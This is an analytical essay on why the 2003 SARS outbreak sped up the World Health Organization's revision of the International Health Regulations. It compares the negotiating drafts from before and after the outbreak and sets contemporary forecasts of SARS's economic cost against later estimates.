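# Why the SARS outbreak broke the deadlock over international health law reform

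## The health rules, the stalled revision and the SARS outbreak

The International Health Regulations (the Regulations) are the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on how states report and respond to diseases that may cross borders. They go back to a conference in Paris in 1851, where European governments looked for protection from cholera that would not hold up shipping with a different quarantine in every port. In 1951 WHO replaced a dozen older agreements with a single code, and in 1969 it reissued the code under its present name. In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO member states, asked for a thorough revision, and the work dragged. Then in 2003 a new disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), spread from southern China to some 30 countries. Two years later the Assembly adopted a new text. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary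 Conventions to Global Health Security*, ranks it among the most radical changes in international health law since the nineteenth century. (Fidler, an international lawyer, had written a legal analysis of the draft for WHO, so this is the view of someone close to the work.)

### The bargain of 1969

Under Article 3 of WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969), a government that found one of the listed diseases on its territory had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours. In return, other governments agreed under Article 24 not to go beyond the Regulations' measures for travellers and goods from the infected area.

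The 1951 code covered six diseases and the 1969 text covered four. In 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, the Assembly removed it from the list, leaving cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three that delegates had discussed in Paris 130 years before. Governments therefore had no duty to report AIDS cases when the disease appeared. WHO argued that countries which demanded AIDS-free certificates from travellers were breaking the Regulations, because the text did not provide for such a document. Governments generally ignored this argument, which Fidler thinks was legally weak.

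WHO also depended on the affected government for information. It could investigate an outbreak only with that government's consent and could not act on reports from other sources. A Director-General broke this rule once, in 1970, by announcing a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported. He admitted at the time that the Regulations gave no support for doing so.

In WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2002), the Secretariat (WHO's permanent staff) attributed governments' reluctance to report outbreaks to fear of losing trade and tourism. The fear was realistic, because other states routinely imposed tighter restrictions than the regulations allowed. India lost an estimated $1.7 billion in the plague scare of 1994, according to WHO's *Global Crises* (2002). Nobody enforced the duty to report or the limit on restrictions, and each failure made the other worse. A government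 that expected its neighbours to overreact had a strong reason to hide an outbreak, and neighbours that expected this had little reason to trust official figures. The three-disease list was the easiest fault to describe but probably not the most serious, because governments that failed to report the listed diseases would also have failed to report any added to the list.

### How WHO makes binding rules

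Most treaties bind only the states that sign up to them. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) follows this pattern for conventions. Under Article 19, the Assembly must pass them by a two-thirds vote, and each state must then accept them through its own constitutional process. Under Articles 21 and 22, however, the Assembly can adopt regulations on the spread of disease that come into force, after due notice, for every member that does not reject them or enter reservations within a stated period. Article 60 requires a two-thirds vote for "important questions" but does not include regulations among its examples, so by default a simple majority is enough to adopt them.

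In a more recent case, WHO notified states of amendments in 2022. States had 18 months to object, and the amendments took effect after 24 months. A late objection would have no effect, according to the notice, which the Government of Canada has published.

This procedure is much easier for a reformer than ratification, because parliaments don't have to approve the change first and a government that wants to stay out has to refuse it. But the procedure cannot explain why reform came in 2005, because it had been available since 1948. As Fidler points out, members had made little use of it, and their most prominent change was to take diseases off the list. The Secretariat also aimed for worldwide consensus rather than a narrow vote. It told the Executive Board, the smaller body that prepares the Assembly's decisions, that the Regulations would work only as far as countries accepted them. A sizeable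 group of unwilling governments could therefore still have held up the text, despite Article 22.

### The revision before SARS

Experts convened by WHO in December 1995 wanted to replace the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, meaning groups of symptoms that a doctor can report before a laboratory has identified the cause. A draft of January 1998 made this change and named five syndromes, including acute haemorrhagic fever, acute diarrhoea and "acute respiratory syndrome". On its face, the draft would have covered SARS, which appeared five years later. It also let WHO use information from sources other than governments, and it set up a Committee of Arbitration that could give binding rulings on excessive trade and travel measures.

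WHO tested syndrome reporting in 22 countries (21 according to another WHO document) between October 1997 and March 1999. Health services found syndromes hard to report. A worse problem for a legal text was that nobody could attach fixed control measures to a syndrome. Acute diarrhoea, for example, may be cholera, or it may have one of many other causes that require no action at a border. WHO concluded that the method was useful within a country but unsuited to international rules.

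Under the next, more ambitious proposal, states would report any "public health emergency of international concern". The term roughly means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. In 2001, WHO gave the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control the job of working out how an official would recognise such an emergency.

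The deadline for the revision slipped from May 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004, and by December 2002 the Secretariat expected to have a text ready for the Assembly of 2005. Fidler blames the failed trial and also the wider scope of the Regulations, which meant WHO had to spend years checking that they were compatible with World Trade Organization law. Once the list of diseases was removed, the list of maximum measures for each disease had to be removed too. The arbitration committee might have filled part of that gap, but the proposal for compulsory rulings was soon dropped.

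The revision also seemed less urgent than the narrow scope of the Regulations would suggest. From 1997 WHO had been building what became the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which collected reports from laboratories, news media and private organisations as well as governments. Between January 1998 and March 2002 WHO and its partners used it to investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. WHO had authority under the Regulations to do this only for the three listed diseases, but the network worked anyway, and Fidler suggests that its success may have weakened the case for revising the Regulations quickly.

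"Deadlock" is a slightly misleading word for these years. There were missed deadlines, a failed experiment and some hard technical questions, but little open conflict between governments, which did not yet have a complete text to fight over. At the end of 2002 WHO still described the move from the technical to the political level as a task for the following year. SARS is therefore more likely to have made governments pay attention to slow administrative work than to have broken a political blockade.

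### The outbreak

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province. Chinese authorities did not openly report the early cases, and according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the first official report reached WHO on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and passed the virus to at least 12 other guests and visitors. Travellers from the hotel started outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and an emergency travel advisory on 15 March. In April it advised the public to consider postponing all but essential travel to Hong Kong, Guangdong, Beijing, Shanxi and Toronto, although the Regulations gave it no explicit authority to do so. Doctors had no vaccine or treatment, so health services isolated patients and traced their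 contacts, which was enough to stop the outbreak. On 5 July WHO took Taiwan off its list of areas with local transmission and announced in *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) that the last known chain of infection had been broken. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and areas. More than a fifth of the patients were health workers. SARS was not one of the three diseases listed in the Regulations, so no government, including China's, had been obliged to report it under them.

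### What the Assembly adopted in 2005

After the outbreak the pace changed. The Assembly called in May 2003 for the revision to go forward to completion, the Secretariat circulated a full draft in January 2004, and a working group open to all member states negotiated the text in three sessions between November 2004 and May 2005. The Assembly adopted it on 23 May 2005, and it came into force in 2007. WHO had proposed much of its content in 2002, before SARS. The main changes from the 1969 rules are these:

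- Governments must report any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, whatever the cause, so a chemical or radiological release can count as well as an infection. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread across borders, and whether it is likely to bring travel or trade restrictions. Two yeses mean that the government must notify WHO. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype goes straight to WHO without the test.
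- The government has 24 hours to notify, counted from its assessment of the event. Under the old rule the clock started when the health administration learned of the first case. The new one leaves a reluctant government a little more room.
- WHO may use unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. The Director-General can also declare an emergency and recommend what states should do about it.
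- States may go beyond WHO's recommendations on travel and trade, but not with measures more restrictive or intrusive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. This is the softest part of the text, since the recommendations do not bind and no compulsory arbitration stands behind them. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, reports that several countries imposed restrictions in the influenza pandemic of 2009 that WHO had not recommended, though some changed course after WHO contacted them.
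- Every state must build and maintain the capacity to detect, assess and report health events and to respond to them. The old Regulations had asked for such capacity only at ports, airports and frontier posts.

Fidler adds a further change, the duty to respect human rights when applying health measures to travellers, which no earlier version had contained.

### Five explanations

After almost eight years of work, governments still had no text they could vote on, yet they adopted one a little over two years after the global alert. Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point". That seems right as a description of the pace, but it doesn't explain what it was about SARS that moved governments, or whether other events of the same years moved them as much. The December 2002 timetable complicates the claim, because the Secretariat was already aiming for 2005 before anyone at WHO had heard of SARS. Why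 governments agreed when they did is also a separate question from why they agreed to this text, and an explanation can answer one well and the other badly. The distinction matters for debates on AI, in which some people expect a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, to bring governments to an agreement.

The most obvious explanation is economic. SARS was expensive for Asia and Canada, and governments may have decided that stricter rules would cost less than another such outbreak. If so, the governments that lost the most should have pushed hardest for the revision or dropped earlier objections. They should also have had estimates of their losses while they negotiated, since figures that economists worked out years later can't explain governments' motives in 2004. But some of the losses may have come from WHO's own travel advisories, so a hard-hit government could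 just as well have wanted to limit WHO's powers.

Another possible explanation is that China stopped obstructing the revision because its concealment of the early cases had damaged its reputation. Supporting evidence would include a change in China's position after the spring of 2003 that Chinese officials or documents link to foreign criticism. It would also help if other governments had condemned the concealment as a breach of a norm (a shared expectation about how a state ought to behave), since no law had required China to report. The explanation also depends on China having obstructed the revision beforehand. This is uncertain, since China was one of only six countries that had sent WHO written comments on the revision by the end of 2002.

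Avian influenza and bioterrorism are rival explanations to SARS for the revision's progress, and they can be tested largely by their dates. The large outbreak of the H5N1 strain in Asian poultry came in 2004, so it cannot easily explain why the revision sped up in 2003. It could explain why governments kept working on the revision, in which case later drafts should contain provisions on influenza that the earlier ones lacked. The anthrax letters in the United States date from October 2001, a year before the first SARS case. If they had been decisive, the revision should have sped up during 2002, and the clause on deliberate releases that the US government wanted should have survived the negotiation.

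Finally, the credit may belong to WHO's leadership, which had proposals ready and acted in 2003 as though it already had the powers it was asking for. Secretariat proposals that reached the final text intact would support this explanation, as would testimony from negotiators, preferably government ones, that WHO's conduct during the outbreak changed their minds. WHO's own staff have an interest in telling the story this way, so Hardiman's different emphasis carries some weight. Writing from the WHO department in charge of the Regulations, Hardiman says that once the intergovernmental talks began, member states "took control of the draft" and negotiated changes to every aspect of it.

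## What the negotiating documents show before and after SARS

The five competing explanations all try to account for a change of pace, so this section first checks how much changed. It does so by comparing four dated versions of the resolution that set up the negotiation, all from WHO's own papers. The Secretariat drafted the first in December 2002 and the Executive Board amended it in January 2003, both before WHO had any official report of SARS. The Director-General proposed more changes on 16 May, and the Assembly adopted the last version on 28 May, while the outbreak was still going on. Only the changes made in May could be effects of SARS, and they may also have other causes.

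### The plan of January 2003

The first version of the resolution came at the end of a report that WHO's Secretariat sent to the Board on 15 December 2002 (document EB111/34). The Secretariat planned to finish a "technical composite draft", which would put all the proposals together for the first time, by the end of that month. A workshop would then deal with legal problems such as compliance and conflicts with other treaties, followed by regional meetings in 2003, the working group, and a vote in the Assembly of 2005. The draft resolution created the working group but contained no date, and it left the Director-General to convene the group "at the appropriate time".

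WHO's Executive Board adopted its own version, EB111.R13, on 24 January 2003, and made it firmer in most respects. Members wrote the 2005 date into the resolution and specified that the Assembly would act under Article 21 of the Constitution, so that the opt-out procedure would apply. They changed the working group's job from drawing up a draft to reviewing one, and told the Director-General to bring it a text with "as much consensus as possible". They also added a clause on the use of disease agents by terrorists. But they made the resolution weaker in one respect by allowing the group to meet only if the Board agreed in January 2004, so the Board could still postpone the whole negotiation.

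The first official report of the outbreak in Guangdong reached WHO on 11 February, eighteen days after the Board's decision, and the global alert followed a month later. So the governments on the Board had chosen a date, a legal form and a forum before SARS could have influenced them. Their choices were only recommendations to the Assembly, which could change them.

On 24 March, twelve days after the alert, WHO's Secretariat sent the Assembly an updated report. It kept the 2005 date and did not mention SARS. The omission probably means little, since most of the text repeats the December report and officials may well have finished it before the alert. The report also postponed the composite draft, which the Secretariat had promised by the end of 2002, to "before May 2003". The Secretariat had therefore missed the first step in its timetable before the alert.

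### What the Assembly added in May

According to the Secretariat, the composite draft went out for international review just as doctors were recognising SARS as a new disease. On 16 May, WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, proposed amendments to the Board's resolution based on the response to the outbreak. On 28 May, the Assembly adopted the resolution with further changes as WHA56.28.

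WHO's final resolution repeats, almost word for word, the January 2003 text on the 2005 date, the working group, its mandate and the condition that the Board agree in January 2004. Governments could have responded to SARS by moving the vote to 2004 or dropping the condition, but they did neither. Fidler (2004), in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, writes that SARS accelerated the revision, and in the next sentence that the Assembly told the Secretariat in May 2003 to have a final draft ready for 2005. The Board had already recommended that schedule four months earlier, though the order of Fidler's sentences suggests that SARS led to it.

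These are the parts that were new in May:

- **SARS itself.** A new recital in the preamble cited the outbreak as proof of "the inadequacy of the current Regulations" and of an urgent need for WHO to take actions they did not cover. Brundtland proposed it and the Assembly left it alone.
- **Contact at all hours.** Each government should immediately set up a standing task force, with an official whom WHO could reach at any time. This also came from Brundtland and passed unchanged.
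- **Unofficial reports.** The Director-General should take into account reports from sources other than governments and check them by established epidemiological methods. The Assembly accepted this too.
- **Alerts.** Brundtland asked for a mandate to alert other countries to a serious threat after informing the government concerned. The Assembly agreed, but only on the basis of "criteria and procedures jointly developed with Member States".
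- **Visits.** Brundtland's text had WHO teams conducting on-the-spot studies, when necessary, after informing the government. In the Assembly's text WHO would "collaborate with national authorities" in conducting them, which is a good deal weaker.
- **Animals.** The Assembly added a recital on the part animals play in human disease, and asked for veterinary and agricultural experts to have a hand in the revision. Brundtland's proposal had nothing on this.

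The Secretariat used the outbreak to get political backing for things it was mostly doing already, and governments gave that backing but attached conditions wherever WHO might bypass them. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), issued the same day, presented the result favorably, saying that the resolution "confirms and underlines" WHO's authority to check outbreaks through unofficial sources and on-the-spot investigations. "Confirms" is fair for the unofficial sources, since, as Fidler points out, the Assembly had already approved their use in May 2001, but it overstates the support for investigations because delegates had just qualified that clause. The resolution also changed no law, since it contained only requests to the Director-General and appeals to governments.

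The Assembly passed a second resolution that day, WHA56.29, on SARS. All 192 member states approved it, according to UN News' *Annual UN health forum adopts resolution calling for support to control SARS* (2003). They urged one another to report cases "promptly and transparently" and to follow WHO's guidelines on surveillance and international travel, and they thanked WHO for its "crucial role". They also told the Director-General to use the lessons of SARS when revising the Regulations.

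A less appreciative paragraph of the same resolution deals with WHO's classification of areas with recent local transmission, the kind of label that deters visitors. Governments asked the Director-General to review the classification "through close interactive consultation" with the countries concerned, and in a way that limited the economic damage. They did so while acknowledging that nobody could yet predict the course of the outbreak. Even at the point of greatest alarm, then, they wanted both a stronger WHO and more control over it.

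### Where the ideas came from

Much of what the Assembly adopted in 2005 had been written down years earlier. In December 2000 the Secretariat wrote a first version of *Global Crises, Global Solutions*, which WHO presented to a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport. This version set out ten "core concepts" for the new Regulations. The 2002 edition, published a year before SARS, has the same ten in the same order.

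The draft of January 2004 turned these concepts into 55 articles and ten annexes. Arai-Takahashi (2004), in *The World Health Organisation and the Challenges of Globalization*, checked that draft against the ten concepts and could cite articles for eight of them. The Secretariat then collected governments' reactions in WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004). The working group's Irish chair tried to reconcile the positions in a compromise text, published as WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005). We can use these documents to date each main idea roughly.

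| Element of the 2005 text | Earliest appearance | What happened to it later |
|---|---|---|
| WHO may use unofficial reports | Expert consultation of December 1995, then the draft of January 1998 | The Assembly backed the practice in May 2001 and again in May 2003 |
| Governments report any emergency of international concern | WHO's paper of December 2000, as a "risk of urgent international importance" | The Assembly used the present name in May 2001, and the four tests were in place by 2002 |
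| A national contact point, reachable at all times | December 2000 | The Assembly urged something similar in May 2003 |
| Minimum national capacity to detect and report | December 2000 | In 2004 governments asked for money and a grace period |
| Confidential early contact with WHO | December 2000 | The January 2004 draft spelled out when confidentiality ends |
| WHO recommendations fitted to the event | December 2000 | The chair's text of January 2005 defined them as "non-binding advice" |
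| Notification within 24 hours | The 1969 Regulations, for listed diseases only | In January 2005 the choice between 24 and 48 hours was still open |
| A committee that must advise the Director-General on emergencies | The draft of January 2004 | Governments asked for independent experts and a hearing for affected states |
| A short list of diseases to report in every case | December 2000, as a possibility | The January 2004 draft left it out, and many governments wanted it back |

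The test for an emergency shows most clearly how far the work had got. In the December 2000 paper it had nine criteria, which WHO had tried out during the syndrome study. They included a high profile in the international media, an outbreak in a crowded area and the country's ability to contain the event. By 2002 the Secretariat had cut them to the four that officials use today. The rule that meeting two criteria is enough appeared no later than the January 2004 draft.

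The 24-hour deadline predates SARS and WHO's long wait for word from Guangdong, since the 1969 Regulations had the same limit. In the 2002 paper, the Secretariat asked only that governments notify "promptly". In January 2005 the chair still had both 24 and 48 in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Delegates had yet to settle whether the old limit should apply to a much wider class of events, and at least some delegations apparently wanted to double it.

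The expert committee is more likely to be a product of the outbreak. In 2000 the Secretariat wanted WHO's recommendations to come from "one single point within WHO" after quick and broad consultation, but said it had not yet found a workable format. The 2002 paper is no more specific. In the spring of 2003 WHO issued its travel advisories without any agreed procedure. The next draft required the Director-General to seek the views of an Emergency Committee before declaring an emergency or recommending measures. According to Arai-Takahashi, the committee was to consist of senior health experts from within WHO, so the Secretariat would in effect have been advising itself. In the 2004 consultations several governments asked for independent experts instead, and several wanted an affected state to be able to put its case to the committee, a right that Article 49 of the adopted text provides.

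The committee first appears in the Secretariat's own draft, and a "transparent process" for recommendations was one of the ten concepts from the start, so some such body would probably have been proposed without SARS. Although the order of events and the two resolutions of May 2003 are consistent with governments inventing the committee to restrain WHO after the advisories, SARS more likely explains why governments cared who sat on it and whom it heard. This is an inference, because the Secretariat's summary doesn't name the governments that made the requests. A demand for a hearing would be much stronger evidence if it came from Canada or China than from a country that SARS never reached.

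On two other points, the papers show that WHO asked for more around the time of SARS and then settled for roughly what it had wanted in 2000. The first is the force of its recommendations. In 2000 the Secretariat had in mind non-binding recommendations for most events and binding measures only for a few listed diseases. By 2002 it included applying WHO's recommended measures among states' core obligations. The January 2004 draft continued in this direction. By Fidler's account, several of its articles prohibited restrictions on traffic unless WHO had recommended them or another agreement authorised them. Governments replied in the consultations that a state might have good reasons to go further than WHO advised, provided it gave a scientific justification. A year later the chair defined WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice".

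The proposals on access also changed. In 2000 the Secretariat proposed to *offer* a response team. In May 2003 Brundtland asked for teams that would go in after informing the government. In 2004 many governments insisted on consent, and the chair's text went back to an offer, adding that WHO could share what it knew with other states if the government refused. That addition matters because a government that refuses help then loses control over what other states learn. But it too had a precedent in the 2000 paper, where the Secretariat described something close to what WHO did in 2003. It wrote that if a government failed to notify an apparent emergency, WHO would "need to inform other Member States for their protection" and might issue recommendations.

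### How much credit SARS can take

These dates show that the reform began before SARS. The mandate was eight years old, the main concepts were more than two years old, and the Board had fixed the schedule before the first official report of the outbreak.

It is more plausible that SARS mainly changed the content, but there were fewer changes than the drama of 2003 might suggest. SARS became one of the diseases that governments must always report, and veterinary experts got a place in the process. The outbreak also seems to have made governments warier of WHO acting alone. Some of that wariness would have appeared anyway, because governments usually add safeguards when officials hand them a draft that will bind them. The wording of May 2003 is harder to explain this way, because the Assembly wrote it during the outbreak in direct reply to proposals about SARS.

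However, the date of a proposal shows only when somebody at WHO wrote it down, which is not the same as when governments were ready to accept it. Experts recommended using unofficial reports in 1995, and delegates were still discussing the article on them nine years later. In the chair's text of January 2005, a footnote to that article cites the resolution of May 2003 as the Assembly's request to the Director-General. The footnote is probably the clearest trace of SARS in the negotiating text, because the chair chose to support an idea much older than the outbreak by citing a resolution passed during it. SARS may also have lent authority to other old proposals that have no such footnote.

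The remaining interpretation is that SARS helped governments meet a deadline they already had, and participation levels seem to support it. The number of countries that had sent written comments rose from six in December 2002 to 46 two years later, and WHO counted delegates from 155 member states at the working group's first session in November 2004. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of SARS, because there was no complete draft to comment on in 2002. Governments were also already involved in the revision before the outbreak. About 70 countries had people in an online discussion forum, and 57 had named a contact point by the spring of 2002. But naming a contact point takes less effort than sending a delegation to Geneva for two weeks.

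The timetable is stronger evidence. Almost every intermediate step ran late, even after SARS. The Secretariat had planned the regional meetings for 2003, but the regional consultations on the draft ran from March to July 2004. SARS itself may have caused some of this delay, since the WHO department responsible for the revision, communicable disease surveillance and response, also had to respond to the epidemic. The working group did not meet until 1 November 2004, about six months before the vote. After two weeks it had replaced the Secretariat's text with a compilation of proposals from member states, which was still far from an agreed treaty text, so this would have been a natural time to ask for another year.

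The delegates arranged an extra session for February 2005. At the request of what she called "a very large number of Member States", the chair wrote a compromise text by 24 January, leaving out any proposal on which she saw no chance of consensus. The delays all came in the earlier stages, and the negotiators made up for them at the end. This suggests that the deadline mattered to them, whereas WHO had missed all five of the earlier target dates in Fidler's account.

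Without SARS, the sixth date would probably have slipped too, judging by the first five and the late composite draft. But the earlier delays had particular causes, and WHO had dealt with some of them by the end of 2002. It had given up on syndromes and was testing the new criteria with member states. A Board resolution also backed the 2005 date, which may have made it harder to abandon. A delay of a year or two seems more likely than a collapse of the effort.

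The negotiating documents cannot establish whether SARS broke the deadlock, because they record what delegates agreed but seldom why. The Secretariat wrote most of them and had good reason to present its plans as being on course. The documents also cannot separate the effect of SARS from that of governments' other concerns at the time. When delegates decided in November 2004 to continue negotiating, SARS had been over for sixteen months, and avian influenza had been spreading through Asian poultry for most of that year.

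## Economic estimates: what SARS cost Asia and Canada

Forecasts of what SARS would cost differ a good deal from later estimates of what it did cost. In the spring of 2003 economists had to rely on models and business surveys, and only later could they look for the outbreak's effects in official statistics. If governments revised the Regulations to avoid another loss like that of 2003, the forecasts are the better guide to their motives, because they reflect what governments believed at the time. The later studies show more clearly where the losses came from, which affects what kind of rules a government would want.

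### Forecasts made during the outbreak

The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin presented an estimate in Tokyo on 11 and 12 May 2003, about two weeks before the Assembly adopted its resolutions. A revised version appeared in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). They argued that medical bills and lost working time could not amount to much, since SARS had killed fewer than 800 people, and that the damage came from the way consumers and investors reacted. They represented this reaction as three shocks to the economies of China and Hong Kong:

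- **Less demand for services.** Customers buy 15% less from the industries most exposed to SARS, such as shops, hotels, restaurants and transport.
- **Higher business costs.** It costs firms in those industries 5% more to operate, partly because of measures to prevent infection.
- **A higher country risk premium.** Investors want an extra return of two percentage points a year before they will hold Chinese or Hong Kong assets. Some of them move their money elsewhere, firms invest less, and the economy ends up with less capacity to produce.

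Financial analysts estimated the sizes of the shocks from early data, and the economists halved them because the outbreak lasted about six months. For other countries, the economists scaled the shocks down using an index based on tourist flows, distance from China, the number of cases and similar factors. They then ran the shocks through G-Cubed, a computer model of the world economy that links countries through trade and capital flows. The cost of SARS is the difference in output between this run and one without the shocks.

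In the model, a single outbreak cost the world close to $40 billion in 2003. Hong Kong lost 2.63% of its output, almost entirely because of higher costs in its large service sector. Mainland China lost 1.05%, with the three shocks contributing about equally.

Lee and McKibbin also modeled shocks that start at the same size but fade over ten years, as they might if investors expected a new epidemic from China every year. The world loss for 2003 alone rose to about $54 billion. China's loss more than doubled, to 2.34%, and nearly all of the increase came from the risk premium. In the model, the expectation of further outbreaks costs billions of dollars even if none occurs. A government could save that money by persuading investors that the next outbreak would be caught early, which is probably the best economic argument for the revision.

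The economists admitted that their results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, people know from the start how long the shock will last, but nobody knew this about SARS in April 2003.

The Asian Development Bank estimated on 9 May that SARS would cost East and Southeast Asia between $12 billion and $27.7 billion, depending on how long the outbreak lasted, according to SiliconIndia's *SARS could cost Asia $28 B* (2003). In the worse case, in which SARS continued from July to September, the bank expected Hong Kong's economy to shrink by 1.4% instead of growing by 2%, as The Irish Times' *SARS may cost east Asia $28bn* reported.

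Other forecasts for China were gloomier. Hai and colleagues surveyed businesses in Beijing on 18 April, near the height of the outbreak, and predicted in *The Short-Term Impact of SARS on the Chinese Economy* (2004) that China would lose about $16.8 billion in tourism revenue by the end of the year. The Globalist's *The SARS Scare* attributed to WHO an estimate that SARS had cost the world $30 billion up to April.

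### What the statistics showed later

*The economic impact of SARS* (Keogh-Brown and Smith, 2008) compared forecast losses of $30 billion to $100 billion with statistics from countries that had at least five cases. Where possible, it measured the effect of SARS as the shortfall in 2003 from the average of the same months or quarters in 2002 and 2004. Among the 15 countries and economies for which it found output figures, only Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore showed a noticeable dip in output, though growth rates also dipped in China and Taiwan. The losses rarely lasted longer than a quarter, and a gain of similar size often followed. Hong Kong lost about $3.7 billion, and its output returned to its earlier level before the end of the year.

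In *On SARS Type Economic Effects during Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the World Bank economists Brahmbhatt and Dutta (2008) estimated that SARS cost China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore a combined total of about $13 billion. For Hong Kong, they simply assumed that without SARS the economy would have grown all year at an annual rate of about 4.5%, as it did in the two quarters before the outbreak and the two quarters after it. For the other three economies, they used existing estimates.

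The table compares these results with the forecasts. All figures are losses for 2003 as a percentage of output, except those from the Asian Development Bank's *Asia Economic Monitor* (2003), which are in percentage points of growth.

| Economy | Lee and McKibbin, single outbreak | Lee and McKibbin, recurring outbreaks | Asian Development Bank, outbreak of one quarter | Estimates in Brahmbhatt and Dutta |
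|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.63 | 3.21 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Mainland China | 1.05 | 2.34 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Taiwan | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Singapore | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.1 | about 1.1 |

Only the first two rows, for Hong Kong and China, are a useful test of the forecasts, because the last column's figure for Taiwan comes from another model and its figure for Singapore comes from an estimate made in 2003. Lee and McKibbin's lower forecast was more than twice the later estimate for both Hong Kong and China. The Asian Development Bank's forecast was too high for Hong Kong but too low for China. Hanna and Huang (2004), economists at Citigroup, cut their own figure for China from 1.5% of output to about 0.5% as the outbreak faded.

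The world totals are harder to compare. Lee and McKibbin's $40 billion includes small losses in countries that had few cases or none. They put the American loss at 0.07% of output, or roughly $8 billion, a fifth of the total. Keogh-Brown and Smith often could not distinguish an effect of less than 1% from the normal variation in a series, so their method would have missed a loss this small. Their conclusion that SARS was not a catastrophe for the economies it hit is well supported, but they cannot rule out the rest of the losses in the $40 billion estimate.

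A newer method gives similar results. *The Economic Impacts of a Pandemic* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares each economy with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match its output per head before 2003, and treats any later gap as the estimated effect of SARS. Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan fell below their comparisons in the second quarter of 2003 and then recovered. For China, the paper found no gap that it could distinguish from chance. Satellite images of night-time lighting suggested a longer decline of 2% to 4% in Beijing and Guangdong, but a refined version of the method showed that decline to be fairly short-lived.

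The comparison works less well for the years after 2003, because all four economies then grew unusually fast, possibly because China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Slow damage from SARS could be hidden under that growth. Still, Noy and Shields (2019), in *The 2003 Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic*, also conclude that normal activity resumed after a few months and that the losses were smaller than many people had feared. (Noy worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

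The forecasts were too high partly because forecasters assumed too long an outbreak. In many countries barely a month passed between the first probable case and the last, but some forecasters had assumed one or two quarters. Many people also postponed purchases rather than cancelling them, and investors were calmer than forecasters expected. The Asian Development Bank reported that foreign direct investment in China was 48% higher in May 2003 than a year earlier, although companies had probably decided on much of it before they heard of SARS. Hong Kong's main share index fell by less than 2% between 12 March and 30 April.

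Even the later figures may be too high, because the war in Iraq, which began in March 2003, also discouraged travel. But SARS may have cost little only because health services contained it. Keogh-Brown and Smith mention WHO's alert network as a possible reason, and if they are right, the low cost supports the case for the kind of system that the revision was meant to strengthen.

### Why so few cases cost so much

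The four economies had somewhat more than 7,000 cases, so Brahmbhatt and Dutta's estimate of $13 billion works out to about $1.8 million per case, far more than any hospital bill. Even if treating each patient and replacing their lost work cost $50,000, a generous assumption, the total would be $350 million, less than 3% of the loss.

The rest came mostly from people trying to avoid catching SARS. They stayed away from restaurants and shops, and they cancelled trips. Hong Kong's exports of services, which are mainly tourism, fell at an annual rate of 43% in the second quarter, while spending by residents fell at a rate of 7.9%. Cathay Pacific, the city's airline, cancelled over 45% of its flights at the worst point, according to Doan and colleagues, but goods continued to cross the border with mainland China without much disruption. If illness had been the main cause, factories and freight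 should have suffered along with hotels.

Many people also overestimated the danger. Nearly a quarter of survey respondents in Hong Kong thought they were very or somewhat likely to catch SARS, but only 26 in 100,000 residents did. In the United States, which had 27 probable cases, 16% of respondents thought it likely that they or someone in their immediate family would catch it within a year.

Brahmbhatt and Dutta use an example to show how a small change in perceived risk can change behaviour. A woman is deciding whether to leave a city where there may be an epidemic. Leaving would cost her $100 and infection would cost her $900. If there is an epidemic, she thinks her risk of infection is 60% if she stays and 5% if she leaves; if there isn't one, it is 1% either way. When she puts the chance of an epidemic at 25%, staying has an expected cost of $141.75 and leaving one of $118, so she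 leaves. At 20% she stays. A rumour that raises her estimate by those five percentage points can therefore make her leave, and when hundreds of thousands of people make the same calculation, the city's hotels and restaurants lose their customers.

Some of the avoidance may have been useful, because people who stayed at home had fewer chances to infect one another, though nobody knows how much that helped to end the outbreak. Official information also has economic value, because accurate reports could have reduced some of the fear. However, the first honest report of an outbreak also sets off cancellations.

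### Canada and the travel advisory

The main Canadian source is Health Canada's *Learning from SARS* (2003), which Canadians usually call the Naylor report after David Naylor, the doctor who chaired its committee. The Naylor report compares business with the usual level for the season and estimates losses of $350 million in tourism, $220 million in airport activity and $380 million in retail sales outside tourism, presumably in Canadian dollars. The committee thought it "entirely possible" that all direct and indirect costs could reach $2 billion, the report's best-known figure. The three estimated losses total $950 million, less than half of that.

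A loss of $2 billion was about a sixth of 1% of Canada's annual output, a much smaller share than Hong Kong lost, but Toronto probably bore most of it. All 44 of the country's SARS deaths occurred in the city, and health officials quarantined more than 25,000 people in the area. Lee and McKibbin do not report Canada's loss separately, and their figure for the remaining rich countries, 0.05% of output, is too broad to show the effect on one city.

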